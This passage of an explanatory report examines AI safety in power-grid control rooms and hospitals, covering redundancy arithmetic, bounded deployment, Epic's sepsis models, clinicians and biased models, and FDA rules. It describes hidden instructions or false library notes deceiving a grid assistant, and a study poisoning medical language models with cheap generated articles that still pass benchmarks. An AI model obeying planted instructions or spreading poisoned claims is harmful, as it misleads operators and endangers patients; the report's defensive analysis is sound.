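| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 10,000 |
| A third channel, exposed to the same shared cause | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, each ten times more reliable, 10% shared | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 1 in 91,000 |

The third channel adds almost no benefit. Reducing the shared part from 10% to 1% helps nearly as much as making both channels ten times more reliable, and may be much easier, for instance if it only means giving one channel its own data.

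The 10% is an assumption. Engineers have long failure records for relays and valves, but no comparable records for language models in control rooms. A company that buys two models from different vendors also can't be sure they are independent, because both may have learned from much the same text or read from the same library.

The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker. Suppose the company uses one language model to recommend switching orders and a second copy of it, with different instructions, to review them. An attacker who finds wording that deceives the model may be able to deceive both copies at a time of their choosing.

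### Dividing a safety target among parts

Engineers start with a target for the whole system and divide it among the parts. If any one of several failures could cause an accident, their rates add up, so each gets a share of the total. Aviation regulators did this when they split the allowance for system failures among a hundred failure conditions. If an accident requires several barriers to fail one after another, their failure probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

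Suppose the grid company accepts one accident from bad AI advice in 1,000 years. The assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year, of which one in 1,000 is unsafe, or ten a year. The barriers may therefore let through only one unsafe recommendation in 10,000. The company could divide this between two barriers:

- The operator misses one unsafe recommendation in 10.
- A conventional program that calculates the load on each line misses one in 1,000.

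Together, the operator and the program miss 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000 of the unsafe advice, which meets the target. The company can tolerate an assistant that gives unsafe advice almost every month and an operator who misses a tenth of it, because the program is much more reliable than either.

But if one unsafe recommendation in 100 comes from a false record that also deceives the operator and the program, then

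10 × 1/100 = 0.1

accidents happen each year, or one every ten years. That is a hundred times the target. If the vendor made the assistant ten times more accurate, there would still be an accident every 100 years, provided that the shared fraction stayed the same. The company would do better to make the program read the lines' status directly from the switches. It then needs to check that those readings don't come from one faulty instrument, or it will have repeated the mistake of MCAS's single sensor.

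The operator's miss rate also needs testing. Operators who see good advice for months may stop checking it, so a rate measured in the first week could be too low. An operator who looks at the same altered note as the assistant hardly counts as a separate barrier.

### What the control room needs

The checker should differ from the assistant in its design, data and assumptions. CrowdStrike's validator shows why different software alone may not be enough. For switching, a natural checker is a program that applies the physics of electrical networks to live measurements. It won't catch every problem, since it may have no record of a crew working on a line, but misleading text in a manual can't affect its results.

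In POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says that operators analyse only a few of the billions of plausible scenarios, and that models trained on voltages, power and frequency can make some grid studies up to a thousand times faster. This would be very useful for finding scenarios worth a closer look, but companies could also be tempted to replace conventional grid-analysis programs with learned models. A conventional calculation should still check the chosen action, because the learned model may be wrong in unusual conditions, when operators most need it.

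Limited permissions reduce what an attacker can gain by controlling the assistant. An assistant that can only read documents can still mislead an operator. If it can also close tickets, send messages or change switch settings, a hidden instruction may make it do so without anyone reading its advice. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the assistant has narrow permissions, people approve important steps and operators can undo what it did. They want this to be the default for dangerous or irreversible actions.

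The company should also verify data sources. It can keep a list of approved documents, record who changed each one and show operators the source and its date. Restoring an earlier version should take minutes. Employees also need an approved assistant that is good enough to use. Otherwise, some will turn to public chatbots, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, and paste in grid data. Nobody would then monitor the leaked data or the advice the employees receive.

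A bill of materials for AI would extend the ordinary list of software components to include the model and its version, the data used to train and adjust it, the document library, the cloud services and the update channels. If a supplier announced that one model version was compromised, the company could look up which of its tools used it. Thapa and colleagues consider the available software for these bills immature, partly because vendors don't reveal enough. They also warn that knowing where a component came from does not show that it behaves safely. In the example, the bill could list the model and library correctly even though the note in the library was false.

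A dependency map shows how the tools affect one another, while a bill of materials only lists what is inside each one. The map might show that the assistant, the maintenance planner and the load forecast all take the status of line 1 from one database. It should also include the fallback. If operators would switch to paper diagrams, somebody has to check when the company last printed them and whether they came from the same database.

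Finally, the operators need to practise working without the assistant. An annual exercise could switch it off during a simulated storm. Leaving it running with false information would be better, because in a real attack the operators must first notice that something is wrong. In 2003 the operators could have telephoned neighbouring companies, but for over an hour they saw no reason to.

### Why research results are hard to use

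Thapa and colleagues argue that researchers and grid companies work under different conditions. Researchers usually test a model offline, where they can repeat the test, access the data and limit what the attacker may do. A control room runs day and night, has old equipment and few chances to test, and often depends on a vendor who won't disclose how the model works. A defence that requires frequent retraining or full access to the model may therefore be useless there, even if it did well in a laboratory.

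General principles have a similar problem. Most guidance calls for human oversight, but it seldom specifies who may disconnect the assistant at three in the morning, what that person should record and which procedure replaces it. Thapa and colleagues derive five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would be useful in operation:

| Criterion | What research usually measures | What a control room needs |
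|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | How accurate or fast the detector is | The time from the first unsafe output until the danger is under control |
| Explainability and interpretability | Which inputs influenced the output | Enough information to decide whether to trust, override or stop using it |
| Adversarial robustness | One kind of attack on one model | Safety when an attacker combines several methods |
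| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Signatures, scans and inventories | Verified origins, control over updates and a quick way back |
| Incident response | Separate tools for monitoring and logging | A plan to isolate the AI, keep evidence and continue the service |

The first criterion can change which improvements seem worth making. Suppose a detector flags the altered note in two seconds. The operator then needs five minutes to understand the alarm and ten to reach someone authorised to disconnect the assistant, who takes another five to do it. The whole response takes about 20 minutes. A detector that works in one second would make no practical difference, while allowing the operator to disconnect the assistant would halve the response time.

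The review doesn't establish how likely any of this is, because it counts publications rather than incidents. It covers 226 of the 250 records screened and sorts them by the type of risk they discuss, with 157 under new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 under failures that spread between systems. It describes the evidence on spreading as sparse. It also doesn't show which of the controls is most effective, or whether meeting all five criteria would prevent accidents. To investigate this, researchers could put experienced operators in a training simulator, alter one of the assistant's sources and count how many operators accept the bad recommendation with and without each control.

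Simulations give some evidence that AI can cause problems between systems even without an attack. RAND, a US research organisation, ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, gradually increasing the number of operators with AI. According to its report *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to understand and respond to. The effect may be weaker in practice because real operators can telephone each other and agree on limits, but a company that tests only its own assistant would not discover the problem.

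## Hospital AI: sepsis alerts, explained diagnoses and device security

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. In 2021 an independent test of a widely used American model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Epic's newer version does much better, although most of its alerts are still false. Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice when a model is wrong, but experiments so far have found little evidence that they do.

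### The first Epic model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, after developing and testing it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

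Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's model got 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's documents.

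At the alert setting the hospital used, the stays divided like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. It classified about 80% of all hospital stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

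Doctors had also noticed many of the 843 cases the model flagged. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff who followed up every alert would have found one such patient for every 38 they checked.

One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he called imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A billing code can record that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, and an early warning is only useful if it comes before then. A later comparison of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

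### Predicting what doctors already suspected

A second Michigan study, which covered 77,000 adults, found a more basic problem. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the model's results for three periods:

| Predictions included | Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
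| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and often antibiotics. These orders enter the patient's record and raise the model's score. The model then looks accurate because it is detecting the doctor's suspicion, but its alert gives the doctor no new information. Before the first blood culture, when a warning would be most useful, the model was barely better than chance.

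This failure occurred without an attacker or unusual input. To find it, the testers had to check what staff already knew at the time of each prediction. Testing on more patients would not have revealed it if they had kept counting predictions from the whole stay.

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers chose for each one the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

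| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Alerts that were right | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The old model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model kept most of its advantage when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Epic seems to have largely fixed the earlier fault.

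A hospital that copies another hospital's alert threshold without testing it may miss many sepsis cases. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

The new model is also unreliable in the first hour unless the result of a common blood test is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without that result. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. A hospital therefore still needs nurses to screen new arrivals, and it will need the same routine whenever the software is down.

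### Why the scores disagree

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model silently on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The same scores gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

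Including patients who are easy to classify also raises the score. About two thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. It is much easier to distinguish a septic patient from someone with a sprained ankle than from someone seriously ill without sepsis. With the sepsis definition used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

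Even with the same definition, the method of counting can change the result. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the unadjusted version on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest score, as most studies do. But the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, which is 24 false alerts for every true one.

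As at the water plant, staff who receive that many false alarms may stop reading them. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that the AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and the silence then blocks the later, correct one. Silencing still makes sense if the first alert puts the patient on a watch list that someone keeps checking, but it is risky if the first alert is the only one staff will see.

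In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of the model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Whether alerts save lives

A model can predict sepsis well without helping patients, if staff ignore it or would have acted anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that compared care in which clinicians received an AI system's output with care in which they did not. They found nine, four of them on sepsis.

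The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored more than 590,000 patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to its alert within three hours than when they didn't. But clinicians didn't choose at random which alerts to answer quickly, so the faster response may not have caused the difference. They may have responded faster to patients with clear symptoms, who could have done better for other reasons, or more slowly when they were overloaded and all care was worse.

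COMPOSER, a system at the University of California San Diego, alerts nurses when it predicts sepsis. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues compared 6,217 sepsis patients in two emergency departments before and after its introduction (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). The death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points (*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*), or 17% in relative terms (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*), which implies a fall from about 11% to 9%. The study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, so changes in the pandemic could have affected the comparison.

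COMPOSER also has an unusual protection against distribution shift, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021). The model labels a patient "indeterminate" when the patient's data are too unlike its training data, for instance because of missing values or a typing error. Staff then know they have no prediction, whereas an ordinary model would give them a score with no sign that it was unreliable.

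Randomised trials, which assign patients or wards to the alert by chance, provide better evidence but have mostly measured how quickly patients were treated. In an American trial with 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the first four weeks (24.1 against 22.5). In a Thai trial, 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group (*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*).

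The evidence that sepsis alerts reduce deaths comes from studies without random assignment. It is promising, and faster antibiotic treatment could plausibly explain the fall in deaths, but confirming that the alerts save lives would take a large randomised trial.

Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends as much on who gets the alert and what they do as on the model's accuracy. A July 2026 study of another Epic product, which predicts general deterioration rather than sepsis, is consistent with this. RWJBarnabas Health sent the product's highest-risk alerts directly to rapid response teams in 11 hospitals. According to *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* in Becker's Hospital Review, the teams' call-outs rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, and deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Other improvements in care may explain part of the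 fall in deaths.

### Can doctors catch a biased model?

A doctor who can see why a model reached its conclusion might reject it if it is wrong. In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

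Participants saw the first two cases without AI. In the next six, they also saw an estimate from a model, a reasonably accurate one in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of what had most influenced the model.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The model's heatmaps highlighted the bones, because bone density indicates age. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so anyone who understood the heatmaps could see the mistake.

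| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, about four times as much as the sound model raised it. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore help somewhat, but the study shows they are far from a reliable safeguard.

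These figures also suggest that, without heatmaps, clinicians would do better with the AI than without it only if it was biased for fewer than about one patient in five (2.9 / 14.2). With heatmaps, the limit is about one in three. This rough calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and uses a survey in which clinicians weren't treating real patients. On a ward, they might be more careful or have less time.

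Later studies have mostly tested explanations of good AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant.

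In another experiment in that review, 118 people compared three types of explanation. They best understood and most trusted counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The participants weren't medical experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but the AI's advice was correct in every case. In such a test, an explanation that makes people more willing to agree will raise accuracy. The same explanation could lower accuracy when the advice is wrong, so buyers should also ask for results with deliberately faulty models.

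### Explain the model, replace it, or test it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to explanations added after the fact in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. If it marks part of a lung, the model may have responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a meaningless pattern of pixels. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues caution against making explanations a condition for using a model, and recommend thorough testing at more than one hospital instead.

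In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) prefers models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score, to complicated models with separate explanations. A separate explanation can't match a complicated model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which one. Rudin argues that for data in well-defined categories, such as age and blood pressure, readable models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

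Epic's two models offer some evidence on each side. The first was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and is one of the easiest kinds of machine-learning model to interpret. It used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who saw the list of predictors could have pointed out that doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. But an interpretable model helps only if people who understand the work can inspect it. Epic's was proprietary, and researchers complained that outsiders couldn't examine it properly.

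The second model uses 66 features in a large set of decision trees, which makes it much harder to read than the first, but it performed better at all four health systems. Epic also dropped some methods that had caused problems and let hospitals adjust the model, so the result doesn't refute Rudin. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with a readable model built as carefully from the same data.

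Defenders of explanations reasonably reply that they are useful to people other than the doctor at the bedside. EASA's separate category of explainability for engineers and investigators rests on the same idea. A doctor may think little of one heatmap that highlights a collarbone, but a developer who looks at a thousand heatmaps and finds bones highlighted in most of them knows that something is wrong and has time to find the cause. Ghassemi and colleagues accept the use of explanations for finding faults and auditing systems.

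The experiments support requiring explanations from developers during testing and after an accident, but they don't justify counting a doctor who has seen a heatmap as an independent barrier against the model's mistakes.

### Poisoned medical text

Hospitals are also buying language models to answer medical questions and draft notes. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from web pages that anyone can write. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) investigated how much false text an attacker would have to add to the training data to poison a model.

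Researchers generated articles containing medical misinformation, mixed them into a standard training collection, trained models on the result and had clinicians review the answers. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001% of the text, with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost roughly $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%.

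The effect was modest, but it took very little text and the attacker didn't need access to the developer's computers. The models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, so the percentage may not apply to them.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, which is the more worrying result for a hospital choosing a product. These tests are mostly exam questions. A model can pass them while giving false answers about one vaccine, so a high score is not evidence that the training data were clean.

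Alber and colleagues proposed checking the answers instead. Their program works in three steps:

1. It extracts medical claims from the model's answer, such as "drug A treats disease B".
2. It looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the established relations between them.
3. It flags any claim that it cannot find there.

The program caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 of 85.7%. This implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flagged passage in five was harmless. The check doesn't use a language model to decide what is true, so the poisoned text can't distort its results in the same way. The grid company's load calculation provided the same independence.

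However, the program may flag a correct statement about a new drug until someone updates the database. It also can't detect omissions, so advice that leaves out a dangerous interaction between two drugs could pass. Whoever maintains the database has to protect it as carefully as the training data.

### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats disease. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity duties for any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Its manufacturer must:

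- have a plan to find and deal with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- design and maintain the device so that there is reasonable assurance of its security;
- provide regular updates for known weaknesses, and faster ones for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- give the FDA a software bill of materials that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

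These duties apply to applications submitted since 29 March 2023. A ventilator that the FDA cleared in 2015 can stay in use without meeting them, unless the manufacturer makes a change that requires a new application. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so they will have both covered and exempt devices for a long time.

Section 524B doesn't mention machine learning, but the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists threats to AI, including data poisoning, the theft or reconstruction of models, inputs designed to evade detection, and leaks of training data. It also lists overfitting, bias and performance drift, which can arise by accident but which an attacker could also cause or exploit. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, how the device performs in different groups of patients and how they will monitor it in use.

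A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA for a significant change to a device, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. Congress therefore allowed predetermined change control plans in 2022. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The maker of a sepsis alert could, for example, get permission to retrain it each year, provided that each new version still detects a stated share of cases in a new set of patients.

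Those tests need careful design, because an alert can help create the cases it predicts. Wong and colleagues point out that the usual research definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts both orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect unlikely there. A model repeatedly retrained on such records could still start to predict the effects of its own alerts, as could a maintenance model trained on records of bearings that technicians replaced because of its alerts.

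| Requirement | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 524B, cybersecurity | Binding law; the FDA's guidance on meeting it became final in June 2025 |
| AI-enabled device software | Draft guidance from January 2025; unclear whether the FDA has issued a final version |
| Predetermined change control plans | In law since December 2022; guidance for AI became final in December 2024 |

FDA guidance is not binding even when it is final, but manufacturers usually follow it because reviewers use it to judge their applications.

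### Software outside the rules

Since 2016, US law has excluded some clinical software from its definition of a medical device. It excludes software that supports a health professional's decisions if the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, uses ordinary medical information to make recommendations to the professional, and lets the professional independently review the reasons for them instead of relying mainly on the software. The law also excludes software for billing and appointments. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

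The exemption thus relies on doctors being able to check the software's reasons. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this directly, because software that reads X-rays can't qualify for it. Still, clinicians in that study could see that a model was relying on bones, and many didn't act on that. It seems optimistic to assume that a busy doctor will do better with a list of risk factors.

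FDA guidance from 2022 treated software that raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a medical device, partly because staff have little time to review an urgent warning. Yet when the FDA cleared the sepsis tool TREWS in May 2026, its developer Suchi Saria said that no other cleared product monitored patients for sepsis before doctors suspected it (HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026)). If she is right, hundreds of hospitals have been using Epic's models for this purpose without FDA clearance. Clearance may now become more attractive because it allows hospitals using TREWS to seek extra payments from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

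A general chatbot can also fall outside device regulation if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis, even though doctors may ask it medical questions. The hospital then has no FDA review to rely on, but it can write similar duties into the contract.

A hospital can also run a predictive model for several months without showing anyone the scores, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. The hospital could then count false alerts, as a waterworks could with an attack detector, and would also learn whether the alerts come before doctors suspect sepsis themselves.
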